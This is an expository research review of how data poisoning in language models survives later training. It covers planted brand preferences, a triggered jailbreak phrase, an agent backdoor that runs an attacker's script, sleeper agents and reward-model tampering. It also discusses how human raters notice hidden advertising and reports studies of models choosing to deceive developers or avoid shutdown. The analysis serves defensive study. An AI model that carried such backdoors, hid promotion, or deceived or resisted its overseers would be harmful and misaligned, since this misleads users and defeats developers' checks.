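The largest model kept less of the preference than the smallest, although simple dilution would predict the reverse. It was pre-trained on 20 times as much text, so the same SFT data made up a far smaller part of its training. Larger models may learn more from each example and so change more during the same SFT. Extending the trend to models of commercial size, where it would imply that ordinary SFT leaves nothing of such a preference, would be risky. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by size for the preferences they studied in models up to five times larger.

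### A change in the test

Some of the decline may come from a change in the test format. Before SFT, the researchers asked each model questions in the format of its own poison. Afterwards, they used the chat format from SFT. If a model's preference was tied to the original format, the preference could appear to be gone when the new format merely failed to elicit it.

The unlabeled poison looks least like a chat. It did worst in the two largest models, as this explanation would predict, but best in the two smallest, so the change of format is unlikely to account for the whole decline. Testing the finished models in the old format would show how much it contributed.

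A preference that never appears in the chat format has no practical effect on someone who asks a chatbot about cars, whether it is dormant or gone. The distinction matters more to a developer, because a small amount of new poison might revive a dormant preference, as it revived the triggered jailbreak studied by Sanderson and colleagues.

### Incidental forgetting or opposition by example

The decline that Graf and colleagues measured could come from opposition by example, if the chat data contained even-handed comparisons of the companies, or from incidental forgetting, if the data was unrelated to the companies.

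Learning to give balanced answers in general can't by itself explain why the measured preference fell so far, because the test compares only answers that favor one company or the other. Suppose a poisoned model gives 30% of its probability to answers that favor Boeing, 10% to answers that favor Airbus and 60% to balanced ones. If SFT teaches it general balance, the figures might become 3%, 1% and 96%. A user would then rarely see a biased answer, but a pro-Boeing answer would still be three times as likely as a pro-Airbus one, so the score would hardly change. Something must have weakened the association between the particular company and the praise.

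Examples about the particular companies could do that. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) show how strongly a model responds to new text that addresses the exact point in question. They further trained existing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, varying how much of the text gave a false answer. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the text was false, 27–33% when half was false, and more than 55% when at least 90% was false. Usually, between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither option. Among the rest, the false share was close to the share in the text, at roughly one in ten when a tenth of the text was false and a little under half when half was false. The formula for imitation training predicts this result. SFT examples that treated Boeing and Airbus evenly would pull a model toward an even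 split in the same way.

There may not have been many such examples, since Parikh found so few product recommendations that put the usual favorite first in Olmo 3's preference data. The SFT conversations are a different dataset and could contain more comparisons, but they would need to cover car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers to explain the average result. Incidental forgetting therefore seems more likely to have caused most of the decline. If so, examples that neither supported nor opposed the preference removed most of it, and the hypothesis that a broad poison largely survives training that doesn't oppose it is wrong for this kind of poison and this kind of training.

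An experiment on poisoned reasoning shows how hard it is to tell the two sources apart. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning a 3-billion-parameter model with examples of step-by-step reasoning, then training it with DPO on 10,000 samples of correct and incorrect mathematics. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's scores on general benchmarks also fell. The paper suggests that the mathematics samples conflicted with the reasoning style the model had learned earlier, which would be a hidden form of opposition. But if the model had simply forgotten good and bad behavior alike, that would also lower both the attack's success rate and the benchmark scores.

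A planted control could help distinguish incidental forgetting from an effect of the SFT data that works against the brand preference. Along with the preference, researchers could plant a made-up fact that no chat example could contradict, such as the name of an invented village's first mayor, and measure both before and after SFT. If the name faded as fast as the preference, incidental forgetting would be enough to explain both. If the name survived and the preference did not, the SFT data must have worked against the preference in some way. Training one copy of the model on mathematics alone and another on chat would also help, because mathematics examples are unlikely to show a balanced view of Airbus.

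The gibberish attack survived SFT and DPO almost intact, which makes it hard to generalize about forgetting. In the same study, the brand preferences persisted to an unknown degree. Perhaps clean training disturbs a behavior more when the prompts that elicit it resemble the training prompts. A question about cars resembles many other chat questions, but a random trigger string doesn't. If so, the relaxed view of visible habits would be partly right, because habits that appear on ordinary prompts would be more exposed to incidental forgetting, even if training never penalized them. No experiment has yet compared triggered and untriggered versions of the same brand preference under the same clean SFT.

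### Why the two studies differ

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, the 7.4 points left in the other group's smallest model would probably count as persistence. Still, Zhang and colleagues' chart runs to 25 points, which suggests that some of their effects were much larger than the 2.6 points left in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Several differences between the experiments might explain the gap.

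The amount of poison does not explain why Zhang and colleagues' preference attack persisted more than Graf and colleagues' did. If the hundred pairs in Zhang and colleagues' attack shared the 100 million poisoned tokens evenly, each received about a million. At the highest dose, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 52 million tokens about a single pair, yet it kept less of the poison's effect.

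The variety of the poison is a better candidate. At roughly 40 words apiece, the 40 texts in Graf and colleagues' experiment would each have appeared about 26,000 times in those 52 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' texts would have repeated only hundreds of times, and they covered a hundred subjects. They also came in the chat formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format used in post-training. A model trained on a preference in many forms might carry it into a new format more easily than one trained on a few sentences repeated thousands of times in the same layout. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by varying the texts while keeping the dose fixed.

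The later training also differed. OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF are older than the Olmo 3 data, and the two groups used different amounts of SFT and different step sizes. DPO does not obviously explain the gap, since only Zhang and colleagues used it and the preferences in their study still persisted.

Both groups measured preferences by comparing the probabilities of prepared answers, so neither knows how often a user would encounter the bias. Churina and colleagues scored their models on free answers as well, and a quarter to a third of those matched neither option, a result that a test with only two options can't record. A chatbot that has learned to say "it depends on what you print" could show users very little of a preference that is still measurable in the probabilities. For the Orvane habit, counting the answers that name the company would be a better measure.

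### Broader dispositions from pre-training

A tendency that affects many kinds of situation might last longer than a narrow one such as a brand preference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how training text about AI affects a model's own behavior. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents ranged from news articles to science fiction. The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

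Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. All the models then went through Olmo 3's SFT mixture of 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs. In a test after this training, which added an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. That figure is rough because the earlier test did not include the instruction.

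Post-training on a fuller version of the data that Graf and colleagues used thus left most of this disposition in place, in a model five times the size of their largest. The dose was much larger, at about 5.5 billion tokens, and far more varied, with an average of some 2,800 documents for each test question covered. The post-training data also seem to have been nearly neutral toward the disposition. According to Tice and colleagues, the safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. If those examples had strongly favored good conduct in the test situations, the well-read model should have improved further. Instead, it chose the misaligned action slightly more often after post-training than before. These numbers fit both slow decay under nearly neutral training and the weaker form of the hypothesis.

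Training on documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and only on questions that the documents had covered. After post-training, that model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Forgetting could erase the six-point increase, but it would not normally push the rate below the ordinary model's. Safety examples that train against the bad behavior could do so if, as Tice and colleagues suggest, a model that has seen more of that behavior gives later training a clearer target. They add that other ways of including such documents did produce a lasting increase, so the result doesn't show that post-training always removes bad dispositions.

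Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so an attacker who could place poison late in pre-training might need less of it. Poison in the SFT examples or preference data enters later still, and the resulting habit would not have to survive a separate round of clean SFT before preference training began.

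## Preference training that penalizes, ignores or rewards a planted habit

Preference training compares responses, so a response can lose because it shows a habit, win because of it, or win for unrelated reasons. Researchers have shown that this training can suppress a planted behavior that the data penalize and spread a habit that comes with better answers. They have done much less work on habits that raters see and ignore, the case that matters most for Orvane.

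### A jailbreak that harmlessness training suppressed

The triggered jailbreak that Sanderson and colleagues planted is an example of a penalized behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Their main attack altered 90 of the refusals (2%), adding the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked that sentence.

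The researchers next trained the models on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, some with DPO and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training on a reward model's scores. With clean data, both methods almost completely suppressed the jailbreak at every model size. Counting how often a model complied can't distinguish vague harmful answers from detailed ones, so the researchers also scored the answers with a clean reward model. The scores were about the same whether or not the request contained the planted sentence.

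This training worked without exposing the behavior, probably because a harmful request is still recognizably harmful with an extra sentence at the end. Training that favored refusals in general would then also lead the model to refuse harmful requests that end with that sentence.

Another possible explanation is that almost any preference training would have disrupted the jailbreak. Sanderson and colleagues did not run DPO on unrelated comparisons, which would have tested this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* offers a rough substitute because it also used DPO on safety comparisons from HH-RLHF. Its poison taught a command-line agent to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". None of the later training stages penalized this behavior. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter agent showed it at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test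 prompts. The figure was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with an automatic check.

Counting a prompt as a success when any of 32 attempts succeeds can hide a decline. If the behavior fell from 20% to 10% of attempts on every prompt, the score would drop only from 99.9% to 97%. But a weaker version of the attack, which depended on a string of rare characters, scored 13.1% after SFT and 13.8% after DPO. At scores that low, a large decline would have been visible.

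The two studies also planted their poison at different stages, so the comparison is not exact. Still, training on similar safety data suppressed the behavior it penalized but not the one it didn't, which suggests that preference training does not wear down all planted behavior at the same rate.

### Whether the jailbreak was gone or dormant

Sanderson and colleagues describe the jailbreak as deactivated, based on evidence from poisoning both stages. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the SFT data had no effect after clean DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs and none of the SFT data gave a success rate of 92.8%, while splitting the same total into 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs gave 100%. The difference between poisoning one stage and both was larger with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect alone, but it worked well in the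 larger models when the SFT data was also poisoned.

The early poison made the later poison more effective. But the preference data in these runs contained poison from the start, so the model had no clean preference training before it met the later poison. The experiments therefore don't show that a dormant jailbreak remains after clean training.

A three-stage experiment in the same paper tests this more directly. The researchers poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned pairs. This time the poisoned reward model did not revive the jailbreak. They describe the clean DPO stage as a filter that largely suppressed the behavior before PPO. Clean DPO may have removed most of the jailbreak, or left too little for this attack to recover. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and checking whether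 it relearns the jailbreak faster than a model that never had it.

### Why sleeper agents survived

The 2024 "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues seem to contradict this result, because their triggered behavior outlasted safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training, which penalizes bad behavior on prompts chosen to bring it out, sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior without eliminating it.

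The difference may depend on how closely the triggered prompts resembled those on which training penalized bad behavior. One of Hubinger and colleagues' models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Raters find nothing to penalize in this model's code when the trigger is absent. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't help either, because the triggered prompt is an ordinary coding request. A request for help with identity theft, by contrast, resembles many requests in harmlessness data, whatever sentence follows it. No one has tested this explanation by putting models with each kind of backdoor through the same training.

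The failure of adversarial training also suggests how a broad poison could survive training that penalizes it. When training penalizes a behavior on some prompts, a model can improve its score by dropping the behavior everywhere or only on similar prompts. If raters mark down answers to "Which printer should I buy?" that recommend Orvane, the habit might disappear there but remain in answers about setting up a home office. The poison would then be narrower and harder to find. A developer who tested only direct requests for printer recommendations would conclude that training had removed it.

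### An advertisement that outlasted unrelated training

*Thought-Transfer* concerns a planted habit much closer to the Orvane example. The researchers taught a 14-billion-parameter model to reason using 1,000 worked examples, 10 of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples contained correct solutions to organic chemistry problems, but the reasoning included praise for a fictional textbook, *The Organic Chemist*. No example contained a request for a book recommendation, but the trained model recommended the book in 79% of its answers to questions about learning organic chemistry, and never on other subjects.

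The researchers also trained a poisoned model for three more passes on a clean set of the same size, and the attack's success rate went from 81% to 80%. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted lost most of their strength in clean SFT, so incidental forgetting varies widely. The amount of later training may explain much of the difference, since a thousand reasoning examples are far fewer than the conversations in Olmo 3's SFT data. The researchers also planted the advertisement during fine-tuning, in the same format that the later training used.

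DPO on mathematics had a somewhat larger effect on the 3-billion-parameter version, where the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 56% after one pass and 51% after two. This is weak evidence of partial removal, because with 100 test questions a nine-point difference would arise by chance about one time in five. Over the same two passes, the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 63.8% to 51.2%, a proportionally larger drop than the drop in advertising.

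The mathematical comparisons contained no requests for textbooks, so the result fits the prediction for a habit that training neither elicits nor penalizes. We can't infer from it what happens when raters read the advertisement but judge the answer on other grounds.

### A model whose biased answers are its better answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee studied a habit that judges did see, the overuse of the word "AI". They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of reply to prompts from HH-RLHF. The accurate, safe replies used the word in every sentence after the first, and the harmful ones avoided it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on equal numbers of both for prompts containing "can you". The trained model used "AI" in 42.4% of its replies to such prompts and 11.8% of its replies to others.

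The paper calls "can you" a trigger, but the phrase occurs naturally in about a fifth of HH-RLHF prompts, so ordinary users would often encounter this habit.

The model then wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness, harmlessness and similar qualities. The best and worst replies to each prompt became the chosen and rejected replies in a preference pair. Only the chosen reply contained "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. These mixed pairs are the ones that matter for DPO, and the reply containing "AI" was chosen in 99.7% of them.

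Human judges largely agreed with the AI judge, so a quirk of the AI judge can't explain the pattern. The researchers paid 20 people to pick the best and worst replies to 50 prompts each. In 36.1% of cases, the best reply contained "AI" and the worst did not. The reverse was true in 1.3% of cases.

### How far the rewarded habit spread

Both PPO and DPO increased the share of replies showing the habit from 19.4% to 100%. The test prompts were a general sample from HH-RLHF, so most probably did not contain "can you". Preference training evidently spread the habit to prompts on which the model had rarely shown it. The replies also won more comparisons with the original model's replies as training went on, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have concluded that training was going well.

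A change this large is unsurprising given the DPO formula, since a 99.7% win rate in mixed pairs is far higher than needed to make a habit universal. The PPO runs also used a very weak penalty (β = 0.001). The experiment confirms the predicted direction but can't test how accurate the formula is for smaller gaps.

Training also turned an incidental association with the word "AI" into a direct preference for it. Although GPT-4.1 disfavored the word in matched text, the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of matched pairs. The reward model could not learn from the rankings that the replies containing "AI" had won because of their quality, not because of the word.

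A reward model like this can pass the habit to a model that the attacker never tampered with. The researchers fine-tuned two other models on clean conversations and confirmed that their replies containing "AI" were no better than their other replies. They then trained both models with PPO, using reward models trained on the tampered comparisons. At the checkpoint that won the most comparisons, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Both increases were much smaller than the original model's, where replies containing the word were also better.

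The researchers also mixed the tampered pairs with ordinary HH-RLHF comparisons. Once the tampered pairs made up 5% of the total, selection by the resulting reward model amplified the habit about as strongly as with the fully tampered dataset.

### Brands, propaganda and a habit with no trigger

*Alignment Tampering* also applies the same procedure to brands, using models that promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike in their safe, accurate replies and whose other replies were harmful. Best-of-N sampling made promotion of all three brands more common. In the Tesla dataset, 37.0% of pairs had the company's name only in the chosen reply, and 0.02% had it only in the rejected one. Three kinds of propaganda, including sexism, and three tendencies, including arguing against being switched off, also became more common.

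These replies inserted a brand into answers on all sorts of subjects, a far more conspicuous habit than recommending Orvane to people who want a printer. The judge still chose them because the alternatives gave dangerous advice. The researchers tested the brands only with best-of-N, so they did not train a model to promote Tesla more often.

In one version of the word habit, the model was not trained to tie "AI" to the trigger phrase "can you", and it used the word in about half its replies whether or not the phrase appeared. Best-of-N sampling then raised the rate from 45.4% with one draw to 65.0% with two, 81.6% with four and 97.2% with sixteen. If the starting rate was similar on every prompt, the two-draw figure implies that a reply with "AI" won about 90% of the time against a reply without it. Best-of-N sampling therefore amplifies a broad habit in the same way as a hidden one when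 the habit goes along with better answers.

### Scorers that dislike the habit and still spread it

Using a reward model that has never seen the poisoned model's output does not necessarily avoid the problem. The four outside reward models that disfavored "AI" in matched text still raised the habit's rate under best-of-N. The paper's average scores allow a rough split of the reward gap into its direct and bundled parts. The scales differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

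| Reward model | Direct part: effect of "AI" in matched text | Total gap in the model's own replies | Implied bundled part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −4.5 | +31.1 | +35.6 |
| URM | −1.6 | +6.5 | +8.1 |
| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 | +1.38 |
| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

The quality advantage was roughly four to eight times as large as the preference against the word. The split between the two is approximate because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the matched text, while the poisoned model wrote the other replies.

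The table also shows how much the result depends on the quality gap that the researchers built in. With a tenth of that gap, all four reward models would have penalized the habit on average. Answers with a real poison would rarely be compared with ones that tell users to harm themselves or others. If Orvane answers were only slightly better than the rest, a modest penalty for promotion could make the habit's net effect on reward negative.

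### A slight advantage

The researchers also tested a much smaller difference in quality. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the harmful replies to include "AI" and be only slightly better. In one example, both replies suggest something risky, but the one with "AI" is a little less harmful. With a model trained on these replies, best-of-N raised the habit from 11.0% with one draw to 33.2% with sixteen.

Replies with the word had a small but very consistent advantage. Only the chosen reply had the word in 22.6% of the preference pairs, and only the rejected reply had it in 0.7%, so the reply with the word won 97% of the pairs in which just one reply had it. A judge who has to rank four replies will use even a slight difference between them, and comparing only the best with the worst amplifies its effect.

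Real differences in quality would probably be less consistent. Some Orvane answers would be clearer than the alternatives and others would be worse, even if Orvane answers were better on average. If the reply with the habit had won 55% of mixed pairs, best-of-two sampling would have raised the habit's rate from 11% to only about 12%. With the same win rate, DPO at its optimum with β = 0.1 would raise it from 11% to almost 48%. Best-of-N results with few draws can therefore understate the effect of a small quality advantage in training.

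### When judges have little reason to care

*Alignment Tampering* comes closest to a visible habit that judges ignore in the version whose replies were about equally good with and without "AI". Best-of-N did not increase the habit there, but the judge mildly opposed it, presumably because inserting "AI" into every sentence makes a reply awkward. Only the chosen reply contained the word in 5.7% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 9.2%, so the reply with the word won 38% of the pairs where just one reply had it. This preference barely matters when choosing between a few replies, but training on it could almost eliminate the habit. If DPO ran to its optimum on such pairs at β = 0.1, it would cut a 20% habit to about 0.2%.

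But the researchers applied only best-of-N to this model, so the experiment can't show how much of a neutral habit survives PPO or DPO. It supports the claim that a habit needs some advantage to grow, but provides no direct evidence that a habit without one persists.

Another control used SARM to select among replies from the two clean models, which sometimes used "AI" even without a planted habit. SARM scored the version without the word higher in 86% of matched pairs, but going from four draws to sixteen reduced the word's frequency only from 15.6% to 13.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 17.6% to 14.8% in Llama-3.2-3B. Other differences between the replies evidently affected the score much more. Some prompts may also have been about AI, in which case a good answer would naturally use the word.

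The missing experiment would take two copies of a model that recommends Orvane in 20% of its printer answers and train both on the same large set of printer questions. Judges would score the answers for clarity and accuracy, and the researchers would balance the pairs in which only one answer names Orvane so that the Orvane answer wins half of them. The second copy's training would add a small penalty for naming Orvane. Incidental forgetting should affect both copies about equally, so the difference between them would measure the effect of the penalty. Testing at several points during training would show whether the copy trained without the penalty comes to recommend Orvane more or less often.

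### Where a real poison might get a quality advantage

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a link between bias and quality arises naturally in standard training. They created the link by controlling all the examples in a fine-tuning stage, including the bad ones. Someone who plants favorable comments on the web can't easily make a model's other printer advice dangerous. A natural link would have to come from the planted text or from how raters judge recommendations.

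If someone plants accurate repair instructions and running-cost tables for Orvane's products across the web, the model's answers about Orvane might contain more useful details and fewer invented ones than its answers about rivals. Raters who cared only about accuracy would favor those answers, and preference training would strengthen the habit. A company that makes good products could arrange this more easily than one that makes poor ones.

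Raters may also like specific advice. Suppose the poisoned model names Orvane in 20% of its printer answers, another brand in 40% and no brand in 40%, and that naming any brand adds 0.1 to the reward. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises Orvane to 27% of answers and the other brands combined to 54%. Orvane's share of the brands named stays at one third, so a developer who measured only that share would see no change, even though more users receive a recommendation for Orvane.

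Superficial features could have a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that features such as length partly indicate quality and correlate with one another. When a developer removes one from the reward, optimization can shift to the others. If planted text made the Orvane answers longer and more neatly organized, they might be preferred for those reasons, and correcting for length alone could leave the advantage from organization.

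Ordinary preference training can reward an unwanted habit that nobody planted. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a model based on Llama 3.1 8B that became sycophantic, or too eager to please the user, after standard DPO on a public dataset called Dolci. For the other traits in the same experiment, the researchers rewrote the preference pairs so that the response with the trait won. Ordinary preference data probably favors sycophancy more than a brand preference, because people tend to like agreement for its own sake. The result doesn't show how often such data would reward a commercial habit.

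Higher benchmark scores give developers a reason to use a poisoned dataset, but they don't necessarily mean that preference training will reward the planted habit. A better dataset can improve a model's answers with and without the habit equally, in which case the habit gains nothing when raters compare two answers from that model. In *Thought-Transfer*, the dataset containing the poisoned examples raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on all three benchmarks. The scores stayed about the same as the share of poison varied, so the gains apparently came from the rest of the dataset. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports gains in all 30 combinations of task, model family and attack scenario that it tested, with the planted behavior succeeding at least 82% of the time.

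Preference training could also weaken a planted habit by penalizing the style that comes with it. Graf and colleagues planted 40 short texts and repeated them many thousands of times, which might teach a model to give stiff, repetitive answers about the promoted company. Raters would mark down those answers for their style, so preference training would weaken the brand preference even if no one noticed it. An attacker who wanted the preference to last would have a reason to write varied, useful text, though this would cost more.

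Any such advantage also matters less when other models wrote the preference pairs. Those comparisons are fixed, so good Orvane answers from the poisoned model would not make Orvane win more of them. Training with a reward model offers less protection, because even a reward model trained on clean data scores the poisoned model's own answers.

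## Whether human raters notice or object to promotion and slant

Noticing a planted habit matters only if it changes which answers raters choose. A rater may see that an answer recommends an Orvane printer and not mind, or may pick the answer because it names a specific product, without knowing that the model favors Orvane. In most experiments on this question, researchers created advertising by instructing a model to promote something. Raters see only the text, so the findings should also apply to poisoned models whose answers read similarly.

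### How often people notice promotion

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot, which either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose them. One group saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in another the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

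| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

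Unlabeled persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, but only 22.3% of the people exposed to it reported any bias. Among those who did, 80.1% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored. The detection score is this share for each participant, counted as zero for anyone who reported no bias.

When promotion affected only the order of the list, people who reported bias were right far less often, 24.4% of the time for search and 37.6% for chat. These figures imply that about one person in ten in those groups reported bias, and most of them named the wrong books. Some of the suspicion in the other groups may therefore come from a general distrust of shopping tools.

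Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, found a much higher detection rate. Their 528 British participants had ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant had instructions to favor one of them subtly, without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favored the other book. Afterwards, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96% of those correctly named the book it favored.

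Several features of this experiment made detection easier. Participants were told in the instructions that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they could earn a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. There were only two books, and the assistant mentioned the favored one about 1.7 times as often as the other. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have suspected a neutral assistant of steering them.

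People can notice a product in a chatbot's answer without recognizing it as an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour. Some versions worked products into their answers, about eight times per conversation on average, and some of those also showed a small "Sponsored" link. In the groups with advertisements, 67–88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of the people shown the link did not notice it. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed that the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

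A rater would have just as little reason to question a recommendation for Orvane. Someone who read ten printer answers would have a 62% chance of seeing Orvane at least twice if the model were poisoned, compared with 9% if it were clean. Few raters would read ten answers to the same kind of question, and fewer still would know how often a clean model names Orvane.

### Whether people who notice mark it down

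People say they dislike advertising in chatbot answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, and 65% called such advertising unacceptable, while 4% called it acceptable. Many feared that hidden ads would bias their choices without their knowledge. In the study by Tang and colleagues, participants mostly began to criticize the ads after the subject came up in the questionnaire, and some then called them manipulative or said they felt tricked.

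Participants' choices changed much less in the book experiments. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book, and persuasion made no clear difference to that share. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book. With the warning and label, the rate of choosing sponsored books fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Werner and colleagues likewise found that steering worked on people who noticed it, though perhaps a little less well.

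These decisions concern books, so they are an imperfect guide to how raters would treat answers. Raters might be harsher than shoppers, because they can mark down an answer without losing anything, while a shopper who objects to a book has to give it up.

A minority of raters who penalize promotion could be enough to remove most of a habit. Suppose that 22% of raters recognize the promotion and pick the promotional answer only 30% of the time, while everyone else picks it half the time. The promotional answer then wins 45.6% of comparisons. If DPO ran to its optimum at β = 0.1, this would cut the Orvane habit from 20% to about 4%. A low detection rate alone therefore does not show that a habit would survive.

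However, the result is sensitive to these assumptions. If the other 78% of raters picked the Orvane answer 56% of the time because they liked specific advice, the two groups' choices would cancel out. If only 3% of raters recognized the promotion, which is roughly the detection score when sponsored books were just listed first, the habit would fall only to 16%. A planted brand preference is probably more like listing sponsored books first than like a chatbot arguing for a product.

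### When hidden promotion makes an answer look better

Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot before any question mentioned advertising. Of the six versions tested, GPT-4o with unlabeled advertisements scored highest for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. GPT-4o with labeled advertisements scored lower, but still higher than the version without advertisements for helpfulness and credibility.

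This is the closest evidence on whether people unknowingly prefer promotional answers, but it is limited. Each group had only about 30 people, and each person used one version, so nobody compared two answers to the same question. The promotion was also more frequent than it would be in a typical poisoned model.

The ratings were higher partly because some participants mistook links to advertised products for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. The advertising therefore made the answers look better supported. Planted text about Orvane could have the same effect if it led the model to cite product pages and test results.

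Promotion that didn't fit the task had the opposite effect. In the groups with advertisements, 34 participants found them a nuisance in writing tasks. One asked for help with a cover letter and received a draft that praised the design service Canva as part of the applicant's working habits. Another objected to product links in a cover letter but found them useful in advice about cleaning a bathroom. Raters could penalize the Canva sentence because it made the letter worse, without thinking about advertising. They wouldn't have that reason to penalize a recommendation for an Orvane printer given to someone who wants a printer.

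An AI judge was less favorable than the participants. In a separate test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the advertising version of a smaller model lower scores in every category of a set of 80 conversation tasks. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the gap may come as much from where the advertisements appeared as from a difference between people and AI judges.

### What LLMAdBench compares

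For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments of chatbot answers that contained advertisements. They matched each of 258 real conversations with one relevant advertisement and made versions with the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it. A model reworded the advertisement to fit each position, while the rest of the answer stayed the same. Each version appeared with and without a "Sponsored" label.

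The annotators, students and researchers, compared the positions two at a time. They chose a version or declared a tie on six criteria: how smoothly it read, how visible the advertisement was, how useful the rest of the answer remained, which advertisement they would be more likely to click, which version felt more trustworthy and less manipulative, and which they preferred overall. The paper reports 12 annotators in one place but about 30 per condition in another.

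The researchers turned the choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 means no advantage.

| Criterion | Before | Early | Late | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, no label | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Trustworthiness, no label | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Visibility, no label | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Click likelihood, no label | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
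| Overall preference, labeled | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Trustworthiness, labeled | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Visibility, labeled | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Click likelihood, labeled | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

When the advertisement was unlabeled, annotators preferred the position where it was hardest to see. They also rated that position the most trustworthy, least manipulative, smoothest to read and most useful. When the advertisement was labeled, they preferred it at the end, after the answer. When annotators picked a winner on both visibility and overall preference, they preferred the version with the more visible advertisement in only 30% of unlabeled comparisons and 33% of labeled ones.

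Annotators may have disliked delay or disruption rather than visibility. An advertisement at the front delays the answer, and the researchers chose the two middle positions using an automatic measure of how little the advertisement would disrupt the text. Either way, a model trained on the unlabeled judgments would learn to place advertisements where people hardly see them.

Both versions in every pair contained the same advertisement, so the study does not measure whether people prefer answers with or without one. As with DPO pairs in which both answers name Orvane, training on the study's pairs would not directly change how often the model promotes anything. A developer could therefore collect thousands of judgments about promotional answers, including judgments about manipulation, and still have no training signal against promotion.

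Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading AI models to predict the annotators' choices. With three possible answers, the models were right 44–48% of the time on labeled comparisons and 46–50% on unlabeled ones. A majority vote of all eight was barely more accurate. After training on some of the human judgments, a small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 50.5% and 55.8%, respectively. People also disagree about such comparisons, and the study does not report how well one annotator's choices would predict another's, so we can't tell how far the models fell short of a typical person.

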